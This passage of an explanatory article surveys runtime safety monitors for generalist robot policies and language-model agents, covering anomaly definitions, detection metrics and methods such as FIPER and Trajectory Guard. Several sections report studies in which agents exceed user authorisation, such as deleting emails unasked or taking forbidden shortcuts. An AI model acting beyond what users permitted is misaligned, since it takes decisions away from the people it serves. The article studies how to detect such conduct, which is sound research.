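# Can safety monitors keep pace with generalist robots and AI agents?

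## What a safety monitor does and how generalist policies change the job

A safety monitor checks an AI system's behaviour while the system acts. It continuously scores the behaviour and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level, so that the machine can stop or a person can step in. Engineers have mostly built such monitors for robots that do one job. Newer systems take open-ended instructions, and much of what they do correctly is behaviour nobody has recorded from them before.

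In robotics, a policy is the learned system that chooses a robot's actions. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow policy used on an electric-motor production line in South Korea. It takes images from two cameras over a worktable and outputs the arm movements that push a power cable into a hole with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres to spare. It learned this from 185 demonstrations, just under twenty minutes of data. A rollout is one recorded attempt, from the start until the cable is in place or the attempt has failed.

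A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera pictures and a written instruction as input. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the company Physical Intelligence, with about five billion parameters. Its input is up to four camera views, a few seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints and a request such as "clean up the kitchen". It plans the next 50 movements at once, as an "action chunk" that lasts one second on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model plans again from new pictures.

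The software counterpart is a language-model agent, a language model that carries out requests by calling tools. Suppose an office manager asks one to free up space on a shared drive. The agent runs a command that lists the largest folders, reads the output, opens a few files to see what they are, and deletes some of them. The log of its steps, commands and results is called its trajectory.

### The monitor's loop

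A monitor repeats the same loop for as long as the policy runs. It takes in what has happened so far, which may include camera images, contact forces, the policy's planned movements or a list of tool calls. It turns this into a single score and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, the monitor raises a flag at time *t* if the score *s<sub>t</sub>* exceeds the threshold *δ<sub>t</sub>*. The robot then abandons the task or a person takes over.

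A safety monitor can use only what has happened so far. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, defines a failure detector as a function that takes the rollout so far and returns "ok" or "failure" as early as it can. This is harder than judging a finished attempt, because a slow robot halfway through a job looks much like one that has stalled.

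A safety monitor can also slow a robot down or have it retry a movement, instead of stopping it. The motor factory runs two loops side by side. In one, a load cell under the motor measures how hard the cable is pressing. Too much force means the cable has stuck, which the cameras cannot see, so the arm backs off by 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again. In the other, a laser scanner in the corner feeds a neural network that estimates where people and objects are. The robots slow down if anything is in the slowdown zone and halt if anything is in the stop zone. Over five hours and ten minutes, 322 of 324 cable operations succeeded. In both failures, the test for a fully inserted cable gave its signal too early, and the cable came loose in later handling.

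### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can flag a successful rollout or miss a failed one. In a hypothetical example, a monitor has scored 100 rollouts, 20 of which failed.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable runs | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and the miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Plain accuracy is 88%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 80%, because 80 of the 100 runs were acceptable. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of bad runs caught (80%) and the share of acceptable runs not flagged (90%). This monitor's balanced accuracy is 85%, compared with 50% for one that never raises an alarm.

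The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that were right (16 of 24, or 67%), and recall, the share of bad runs caught (80%). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. F1 leaves out the 72 acceptable runs that raised no alarm, so it changes with the proportion of bad runs in the test. With 50 bad runs and 50 acceptable ones, the same rates of missed bad runs and false alarms would give 0.84.

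All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. To judge the score itself, researchers lower the threshold step by step and plot the share of bad runs caught against the false alarm rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, bad runs tend to score lower than acceptable ones.

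### One task, one monitor

*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of the single-task approach. The robot picks up a plug and pushes it onto a connector on an electric stove. The team recorded 20 normal runs of about 43 seconds each. They logged data 500 times a second, covering the position and speed of the robot's hand, the force on it and how far the gripper was open.

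They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. They used only normal runs for training, so the network rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The gap between a reading and its rebuilt version is the score. For each signal, the team set the alarm level at the largest gap found in normal runs outside the training data. Any larger gap stops the robot immediately. This method doesn't require anyone to collect or anticipate failures. The team trained separate networks and set separate alarm levels for two other tasks, driving screws and polishing metal.

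On the plug task, the score separated four of the five staged failures from normal running with an area under the curve of 0.98 or higher. These were a person shoving the arm, a missing plug, a twisted plug and a connector of the wrong size. The fifth, a workpiece out of position, was harder to detect, at 0.78. Choosing the alarm level was a separate problem. For the shoved arm, the area rounds to 1.00, but the F1 score, calculated over short windows of data, was 0.54 at the alarm level set from normal runs and 0.99 at the best possible level.

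The recipe works when good runs are alike. If every good insertion produces nearly the same forces in nearly the same order, 20 of them are enough to describe the job, and a departure from them probably means trouble. The same experiments show that monitoring quickly becomes less reliable when good runs differ. In polishing, the force swings widely even in good runs, and the monitor scored below 0.4, worse than chance, on three of the five staged failures. On the plug task, training on 10 runs produced a better monitor than training on all 20 (an area of 0.86 against 0.78), perhaps because the extra runs added variety, as Grambow and colleagues suggest. In live use, small changes in the robot's starting position set off false alarms.

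Agia tested a larger change within a single task, in which two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. Each monitor's threshold was set using 50 successful rollouts with familiar boxes. The test used boxes of other sizes and proportions, and the policy still closed 41% of them. Three monitors scored how far the robots' observations were from those in the calibration runs, treating unfamiliarity as a sign of failure. All three raised an alarm on every run, so their alarms did not separate failures from successes, and their balanced accuracy was 50%. The choice of signal partly explains the false alarms, since a score that measured how much the policy's own plans shifted from moment to moment raised no alarm on 93% of the successes.

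### New tasks, new bodies, new instructions

A generalist policy constantly faces unfamiliar situations, including new tasks. π0.7 can scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones, although its makers collected no robot data for any of these tasks. That leaves no normal runs for fitting a monitor, and *SAFE* argues that collecting rollouts and training a detector for every new task is impractical. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a simple task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Agia needed 10 successful rollouts to calibrate a monitor on a real robot, and Grambow's team used 20 normal runs, so a per-task monitor may now need more data than the policy did.

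Even when demonstrations exist, a capable policy may depart from them and still complete the task correctly. Generalist AI tuned its model on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot was given a banana instead, it used the banana to sweep the block into the bowl. When it was given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it in, a sequence of contacts that appeared nowhere in the demonstrations. A monitor that measured distance from the brush demonstrations would very likely have stopped the robot.

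Changing the embodiment, or robot body, changes the signals a monitor reads. Physical Intelligence had gathered most of its laundry-folding data on light two-armed robots, whose human operators tend to approach the cloth with a tilted gripper. Ai and colleagues then ran π0.7 on a pair of much longer and heavier industrial arms, for which they had no folding data. The model folded shirts with a vertical grasp, which suits those arms better, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, also trying the task on those arms for the first time, managed 80.6%. The heavy arms also take 20 commands a second, while the light ones take 50. Because forces, joint angles, timing and the correct motion all differ between the two machines, a monitor fitted to the light robots' readings has no valid baseline for the heavy arms. This problem may soon be common. According to Dream Labs'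 *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the company's Dream-1 model can control a two-armed robot that is new to it without any demonstrations from that robot. The owner of such a robot would start with no recorded normal runs to fit a monitor to.

New instructions cause a different difficulty because they can change whether familiar behaviour is correct. In π0.7's training data, clearing a table means putting rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in the dish bin. When the researchers asked for the opposite, the model largely complied. The images and motions would look ordinary to any monitor, and the outcome would be a mistake under the usual instruction, so a monitor needs the instruction as an input to recognise that the behaviour is correct. Software agents raise the same problem with higher stakes. Deleting a folder is right if the office manager wrote "clear out the old backups" but a serious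 error if the request was "tell me what is taking up space".

Some checks still work with generalist policies. A robot should halt when a person is in the stop zone, whether it is soldering or folding shirts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a written rule that a robot must never enter a conference room while the room is occupied. A monitor can test any route against that rule, including routes the robot has never taken. Such checks cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down, and they don't show whether the robot folded the shirt. To monitor for anything else, a builder must first decide what counts as an anomaly, and researchers disagree about that.

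### What generalist policies can do in late 2026

Papers on monitoring often cite a success rate of 30 to 60% for VLAs on unseen tasks, but that figure describes the models of 2025. *SAFE* compared it with 80 to 90% on seen tasks. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on seen tasks and of 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They add that in a dataset as large as theirs, it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen. Anyone testing a monitor on "unseen" tasks has the same problem.

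Other models start lower and learn fast. GEN-1.5 averaged a 59% success rate over ten short tasks from one demonstration each, and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, predicts upcoming camera images together with the robot's movements. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, puts GR00T 2's success rate on 50 tasks new to the robot at 40% with no demonstrations and 95% with five per task (less than three minutes of data). Each developer chose its own tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models.

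Robot policies and language-model agents are also becoming harder to tell apart. General-purpose language models now control robots directly. 易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, while the fast version of GR00T 2 took about an eighth of a second. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's account of the same conference, describes agents that write the code a robot then runs. A monitor for such a system may have to read that code as well as force-sensor data.

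Better policies also make a larger share of a monitor's alarms false, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the invented monitor from the table kept its 10% false alarm rate and 20% miss rate on GR00T 2's new tasks. At 40% success, 60 of 100 runs fail. The monitor catches 48 of them and flags 4 good runs, so 92% of its alarms are right. After five demonstrations, at 95% success, only 5 of 100 runs fail. The monitor catches 4 of them and flags 9 or 10 good runs, so about 70% of its alarms are false.

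## Deciding what counts as an anomaly

The calculation for GR00T 2 counted every failed run as anomalous and every successful run as acceptable. Researchers use at least four other definitions of an anomaly, and the choice of definition determines which alarms count as false.

Take a household robot whose owner tells it to "clear the table". In past runs it has carried cups and plates to the sink and put napkins, junk mail and burnt-out candles in the bin. Suppose four incidents happen on four different evenings:

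- The robot lifts a vase, an object it has never handled, and sets it down safely on a shelf.
- It stops with its arm above the plates and never starts again.
- It clears the whole table but drops a lit candle into the bin.
- It clears the whole table but throws away letters that were lying there.

### Five definitions

Behaviour may be anomalous because it is *rare*. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an observation x as an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability distribution of normal behaviour in a given application and τ is a small threshold. The stove-plug monitor from Grambow's team used a high rebuilding error as a proxy for low probability. Distance scores, which measure how far new observations lie from recorded ones, are also based on rarity.

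Behaviour may instead be *out of place*, meaning improbable given the instruction and scene. The test becomes p⁺(x | instruction, scene) ≤ τ. For example, the robot often puts things in the bin, but people clearing a table very rarely put burning things there.

A run is *failing* if the robot is not going to finish the task. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* by setting a deadline T. A monitor should raise an alarm if the policy would not complete the task by T if left to continue.

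Behaviour is *hazardous* if it breaks a stated rule or creates a physical danger. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A rule about candles could be "always (object is alight ⇒ object is not in the bin)". Manganaris and colleagues also describe signal temporal logic, which works on measured quantities and gives the margin by which a rule is met or broken. Under the rule "always keep flames at least 30 centimetres from paper", a robot that never brought a flame closer than 40 centimetres would have a margin of 10 centimetres. A monitor could use that margin as its score.

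An action is *unauthorised* if it goes beyond what the user has permitted. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe the permission as a boundary B with four parts: the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may act. For each action a<sub>i</sub>, an indicator φ(a<sub>i</sub>, B) equals 1 if the action crosses the boundary and 0 otherwise. The agent has overstepped if at least one action crosses the boundary, or Σφ(a<sub>i</sub>, B) > 0. An unauthorised action may still be useful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, although the task did not call for it.

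Monitors built on the five definitions would judge the four incidents as follows.

| Incident | Rare | Out of place | Failing | Hazardous | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the vase correctly | Alarm | None | None | None | None |
| Stalls | Only if it scores elapsed time | Only if it scores elapsed time | Alarm | None | None |
| Bins the lit candle | None | Alarm | None | Alarm | Arguable |
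| Throws away the letters | None | Arguable | None | None | Alarm |

The monitors give different verdicts on every incident. The monitor that flags rare behaviour is certain to raise an alarm only for the vase, where the robot does everything right. It probably misses the lit candle, because the robot has binned candles before and a small flame changes little in the picture. Its verdicts also depend on what past runs contained. If the owner had always kept vases, the vase would raise no alarm, although the robot's behaviour would be exactly the same.

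### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Part of the disagreement can be explained by the three types of anomaly that Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) distinguished in *Anomaly Detection*. A point anomaly is a single observation unlike the rest, such as a card payment far above a customer's usual spending. A contextual anomaly is strange only in its setting, such as a temperature of 35°F, which may be ordinary in winter but abnormal in summer. A collective anomaly is a group of observations that look normal individually but not together. One of the survey's examples is a heart trace that stays too long at a low value that is itself normal.

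The vase is a point anomaly, and the stall is a collective one. A monitor that scores one camera image at a time will miss the stall because each image just shows an arm above some plates. Agia treats failures like this, where the robot behaves consistently but makes no progress, separately from erratic movement.

The lit candle is a contextual anomaly because it belongs on a table, not in a bin. Chandola and colleagues note that whoever sets up the detector has to define the context. This is easy when the context is a date or a place. For the letters, the context is whether the owner still wanted them, which a camera doesn't record.

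### What examples leave out

Manganaris and colleagues divide robot monitors into those with explicit specifications, such as a temporal-logic rule, and those with implicit ones. An implicit specification may be a set of known failure states, a collection of normal runs or the output of a vision-language model. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) describes a demonstration as an incomplete and implicit specification that offers no way to state a safety condition.

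In the table example, the robot's past runs contain no vase on a shelf and no burning candle in a bin. The vase is missing because that situation never came up, and the candle because it would be dangerous. A monitor fitted only to those runs has no information to distinguish the two cases. Someone has to supply that information, either as a rule or through a model that has learned about fire elsewhere.

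Explicit rules make that distinction, but some are easier to monitor than others. "Never put a burning object in the bin" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect the moment the robot breaks it. "Eventually clear the table" is what logicians call a guarantee. A robot that has stood still for an hour has not broken this rule, because it could still clear the table later. A monitor can detect a violation only if the rule has a time limit, which the deadline T provides in the definition from Römer and colleagues.

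### No stock of normal runs

The main argument against defining anomalies by past normal data is that a generalist policy has little or no such data for most of its instructions. Even in ordinary applications, according to Chandola and colleagues, it is very hard to define a region that covers every normal behaviour, and normal behaviour keeps changing. Novelty detection systems usually add each new pattern to their model of normal behaviour after detecting it. This works well on a production line, where harmless new patterns eventually become rare, but not in a home where a robot accepts any request and harmless new patterns keep appearing.

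A monitor could instead judge whether behaviour is unusual for the instruction and scene. Lifting a vase, for example, is quite likely when the instruction is to clear a table with a vase on it. But estimating that probability directly takes many runs with the same instruction and a similar scene. Suppose a home has 50 movable objects and any six may be on the table. That gives about 15.9 million possible sets of objects, even ignoring their positions and the wording of the request. A robot that clears the table three times a day sees only about 1,100 tables a year, so almost every table will hold a set it hasn't seen before.

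This rules out estimating the probability by counting repeats, but a model could still learn it from other instructions and scenes. It would have to learn that the colour of a plate doesn't matter and that a flame does. The monitor's reliability then depends on how well that learning carries over to new cases, and so does the policy's. Such a monitor may therefore be least reliable when the policy is too, so its makers need to test it on tasks it has never seen. *SAFE* instead learns what failure looks like from many tasks at once.

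### Novelty as a predictor of error

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that a monitor doesn't need a perfect definition of an anomaly if its score predicts failures. Neural networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, so an input's unfamiliarity should help predict errors.

How well novelty detection works can vary widely across robot tasks and policies. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested a novelty score on six real robot tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy. The score compares a VLA's internal features with those from its fine-tuning data, and fitting it takes no examples of failure. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how often alarms are right as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. A perfect detector scores 1. The novelty score reached 1.00 after rounding on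 a long kitchen task with a policy called X-VLA, but only 0.58 on a task with cups and a different policy, π0.5. These conditions were favourable because the developers had fine-tuned the policies for the tasks and so had data that defined "familiar". Even so, Seligmann and colleagues call novelty detection insufficient by itself.

Results from a small simulation study can be used to estimate how well novelty alone predicts failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran the robot policy OpenVLA on five tasks it had been trained on, 100 times with normal images and 100 times with a black rectangle over part of the picture. It succeeded 57 times with normal images and 17 times with the rectangle. A monitor that raised an alarm exactly when the rectangle was present would catch 83 of the 126 failures and flag 17 of the 74 successes,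 for a balanced accuracy of 71%. That is well above chance, but the monitor would miss all 43 failures with normal images, which better novelty detection could not catch because those images were familiar.

An input's novelty depends on the training data, but whether it causes an error depends on the model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly, D<sub>f</sub> = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one. A perfect monitor flags every input outside that set and no others. Replacing the model therefore changes which alarms are correct, even if the inputs and training data stay the same. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues apply this idea in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) to software that finds the runway in pictures from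 a landing aircraft. They separate three checks: whether conditions are those the system was designed for, whether the picture resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to be wrong. They consider the resemblance check at best a rough proxy for actual errors.

Novelty becomes a worse proxy for failure as policies improve. If a policy failed at nearly every new task, a monitor that raised an alarm on every unseen task would nearly always be right. With π0.7, which succeeds in most attempts at unseen tasks, most of those alarms would be false.

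Novelty is more useful when combined with other signals. Römer and colleagues tested several monitors on five tasks, with a separate policy for each, and varied conditions such as the size of blocks or the shape of a rope. A monitor that relied on how far observations lay from clusters of past ones flagged 76% of successful runs. Their own method raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned movements are highly uncertain. It caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, the monitor flagged 95% of successes.

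So the objection justifies keeping novelty as one input to a failure detector, especially for a policy tuned to known tasks. It doesn't apply to the incidents with the candle and the letters. The robot moved competently and finished the job in both, so there was no error of skill for a novelty score to predict.

### Three definitions tried on agents' plans

Researchers can compare definitions of an anomaly more directly with language-model agents, by scoring the same plans in different ways. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, January 2026) did this with plans that each contained a user's request and the ordered steps for carrying it out. Some plans were lists of plain-language steps for business customers, such as those of banks and phone companies, and others were sequences of structured tool calls. Advani set aside 6,767 good plans for training and validation.

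Advani had GPT-5 create bad plans by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good ones. In one example, a phone customer wants to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a landline. The corrupted plan adds steps to search for new applications and to check for scheduled maintenance on phone towers.

Advani first tried to detect bad plans by looking for unusual ones. A language model turned each step of a plan into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method averaged these into one embedding for the whole plan. Three standard outlier detectors, applied to these averages, had F1 scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. The test contained 1,000 good plans and 836 corrupted ones, so a monitor that flagged every plan would score 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors. Advani's explanation is that one bad step among several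 sensible ones barely changes the average.

The second attempt treated a bad plan as one that didn't fit its request. Advani trained a small language model to give a request and the steps of its plan similar embeddings, and to give mismatched requests and steps dissimilar ones. The F1 score rose to about 0.82. The method didn't need repeated runs of each request, because the model learned what a fitting plan looks like from thousands of different requests. But the method ignored the order of the steps, and training on one plan format could hurt performance on the other.

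The final model, Trajectory Guard, keeps the matching test and adds an autoencoder, like the stove-plug monitor, that reads the steps in order and compresses each plan into 128 numbers. A poor match suggests the wrong plan for the request, and a poor reconstruction suggests a malformed sequence. The combined F1 score was 0.92 on both the test plans and the validation data. On the validation data, matching alone scored 0.82 and reconstruction alone scored 0.75. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 5% of good plans.

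Trajectory Guard's main advantage over a general language model is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per plan, while the three commercial models Advani tested as judges took 557 to 735. The best of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard, with an F1 score of 0.95.

The result supports judging plans against the request, but GPT-5 wrote all the bad plans behind the F1 scores, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity. As a partial check, Trajectory Guard was also tested on two outside collections of failures. It caught 86% of 3,802 bad trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection included good runs, so these results give no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. Trajectory Guard's F1 score also fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87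 on plans of eleven or more, which Advani attributes to compressing every plan into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

Whether a plan counted as bad also had little to do with whether it was dangerous. Checking for tower maintenance is irrelevant to the customer's request but harmless. An agent that opened a customer's private records to give a better answer could do harm, yet its plan might fit the request very well.

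### Failed tasks and unsafe ones

A monitor can't assume that a robot is dangerous when it fails at a task or safe when it completes one. The stalled robot leaves dirty plates on the table, which is a nuisance, but the robot that threw the candle in the bin finished its job and may have started a fire. Failure and danger do sometimes coincide, as they would if the robot had stalled while holding a hot pan over someone's lap.

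Experiments with software agents show how weak the link can be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, wrote an "authorization contract" for each of 286 tasks. Each contract contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions the user has not permitted. A judge then checks separately whether the agent met a completion criterion and whether it took any action on the list.

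Across 6,864 runs, agents completed the task 6,327 times and exceeded their permission in 1,209 of those completed runs, or 19.1%. The published percentages imply that they also did so in about 20% of the runs they left unfinished. Knowing that a task had failed therefore gave almost no information about whether the agent had overstepped. A perfect detector of failed tasks would have caught only about 8% of the oversteps.

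A monitor that looked for harm would have done better but still missed many cases of overstepping. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some on its own. The deleted emails are promotions, so the user loses only the chance to decide. In the experiments, 36.6% of the overstepping came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct damage to safety or privacy.

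Success rates can even mislead, because a more capable agent can finish more work and also overstep more often. Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks that each offer a permitted route and a tempting shortcut beyond the user's permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs, but only 40% of runs were both complete and within bounds. Llama 4 Maverick crossed the boundary in just 3% of runs, but much of that low rate came from getting little done, as it completed only 27%. Every task deliberately included a shortcut, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

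Of the five definitions, authorisation is the hardest to turn into a working test. Zhang and colleagues could check for forbidden actions because they had listed them in advance, but they note that agents may have overstepped in ways the lists didn't cover. People don't write such lists for everyday requests, such as asking a robot to clear the table. *OverAct* (2026), which tested seven language models, found that they looked up more information than the request strictly required, and that this increased sharply as requests became less specific. A monitor for unauthorised actions is therefore most likely to be needed when the request gives it the least information about what is allowed.

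## Monitoring a robot by its departure from normal behaviour

Developers rarely have a list of what a user permits, but most have recordings of their robot doing a task properly. A monitor can look for failing runs by scoring how far the current run departs from those recordings, so, like the stove-plug monitor, it needs no examples of failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. One of their policies had to put a square nut on a peg. In different runs it dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up.

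### From successful runs to a score

The builder first collects recordings of successful runs, or reuses the demonstrations that trained the policy. The builder then runs the policy's network on each recorded moment and saves its internal features, the numbers the network computes between the camera images and the movements. Next, the builder fits a description of what those features normally look like. While the robot works, the monitor computes the features of each new moment and scores how far they are from that description. Builders usually set the alarm level with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to limit false alarms.

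Features usually work better than raw images. Römer and colleagues tried both and got much worse results from images. They argue that the policy learns in training to ignore visual details that don't affect its movements, while a monitor that uses raw images may treat those details as signs of trouble.

A common way to describe normal features is with the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. For a feature vector x, the squared distance is

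d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the normal features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

Suppose a policy had only two features. In successful runs they average 10 and 20, each has a standard deviation of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If a and b are the departures from the two averages, the formula becomes d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) ÷ 0.36. Now take two new moments:

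- At (12, 22), both features are 2 above average. This gives d² = 1.6 ÷ 0.36 = 4.4, so d is 2.1.
- At (12, 18), one feature is 2 above average and the other 2 below. This gives d² = 14.4 ÷ 0.36 = 40, so d is 6.3.

Both points are an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the centre, and a monitor that checked each feature separately would treat them alike. The Mahalanobis distance is three times as large at (12, 18) because successful runs almost never combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

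The method works best when normal features form a single cluster. If a robot sometimes grasps a cup from the side and sometimes from above, its features may form two clusters. The average then falls in the gap between them, and the monitor gives its lowest score to a moment unlike any in a successful run.

Random network distillation doesn't assume any particular shape. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it as a way for learning agents to recognise situations they had not met before. A robot monitor uses it as follows:

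1. The builder creates a "target" network with random weights and never trains it. It turns any set of features into a list of meaningless numbers.
2. The builder trains a "predictor" network to reproduce the target's output, using only features from successful runs.
3. While the robot works, both networks receive the features of each new moment.
4. The distance between their outputs is the score.

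For example, the target might output (0.30, −1.20) for a familiar moment and the predictor (0.31, −1.19), a gap of about 0.01. For an unfamiliar moment, the outputs might be (2.0, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.9), a gap of 2.1, because the predictor was not trained on such features.

The 2018 paper discusses the objection that a powerful enough training procedure might find a predictor that copies the target on every input, so nothing would look unfamiliar. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for robots. In simulation, Römer and colleagues found high scores much more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

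### One monitor for each task

Xu and colleagues, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, compared nine scores in a system they call FAIL-Detect. They used a separate monitor for each of six tasks. In simulation, robots put a nut on a peg, moved a can between bins, assembled a frame and passed a hammer from one arm to another. A real two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill.

Their most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a bell-curve distribution. The network tends to turn an unfamiliar observation into an unusually long vector, and the score is the square of that vector's length. In 16 comparisons on the simulated tasks, logpZO ranked in the top three 11 times and random network distillation 10 times.

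Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, using the best score for each setting. A builder would probably do somewhat worse, having to choose a score before seeing the results. logpZO is fast enough for live use, taking about 0.04 seconds per time step on the nut task. Agia's plan-consistency score, which the Sentinel system pairs with a vision-language model, took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 plans each time.

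FAIL-Detect had trouble when the task stayed the same but the scene changed. In one test, the towel started crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. In another, the robot wiped up the spill with a green towel, although its demonstrations contained only white and grey ones. When the alarm levels were set using ordinary runs, most of the scores did worse, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and arguably deserved an alarm. They also tried resetting the alarm levels using successful runs in the changed scene.

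Adding a task to FAIL-Detect therefore means training a new scoring network and collecting successful runs to set the alarm level. The policy's own demonstrations are enough to train the network. To set the alarm level, the team used 30 successful runs for towel folding and between about 100 and 1,000 for each simulated task. Recalibrating for the crumpled towel took another 17.

### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

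FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and plans are also uncertain. It uses random network distillation to measure unfamiliarity, and it measures uncertainty by how scattered the policy's plans are. Many robot policies build each action chunk from random noise, so they can produce different plans from the same camera image. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans at each step and sorts the planned hand positions into bins. It then computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of plans in each bin, and adds the entropies for all movements in the chunk.

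Suppose a policy produces 32 plans for moving around a box. If 16 go left and 16 go right, with each group in a single bin, the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, it is 3 bits. Variance could be higher in the first case, because the left and right routes are far apart, even though both are good.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window, since brief oddities also occur in successful runs. Used alone, the unfamiliarity score caught 89% of failures but flagged 55% of successes, while the scatter score caught 92% and flagged 44%. Together, the two scores caught about as many failures but flagged 35% of successes. Their average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO on the same tasks. When FIPER caught a failure, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed.

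One of the real tasks shows why a monitor has to keep checking after the task begins. A robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel, and the researchers sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis beforehand. The opening images looked normal, but the rope sprang back once the robot had laid down one end.

FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% on sorting blocks to 96% on pushing a chair, though the chair result comes from only 20 test runs. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type using results from these same five tasks, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high. They say that 78% may be too low for an assembly line, where missed failures and false alarms are both costly.

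For each new task, FIPER needs a new predictor network, new bin sizes and two new alarm levels. The data for these came from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task. Every policy in the tests did a single task, so the results don't show whether one copy of FIPER could monitor many tasks.

### Jerky motion and endless retries

Sampling dozens of plans at every step is too slow for many VLAs. VLA-FAIL, the system from Seligmann and colleagues, instead compares plans that the robot makes anyway. On most of their tasks, the VLA π0.5 planned 20 movements, carried out 10 and planned again, so the last 10 movements of the old plan covered the same moments as the first 10 of the new one. The monitor averages the gap between the two sets of planned hand positions and divides it by the distance the hand covers in that time. A gap of 1 centimetre scores 0.5 during a careful 2-centimetre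 movement but only 0.05 during a 20-centimetre sweep. The monitor smooths the scores heavily over time, so only sustained disagreement raises an alarm.

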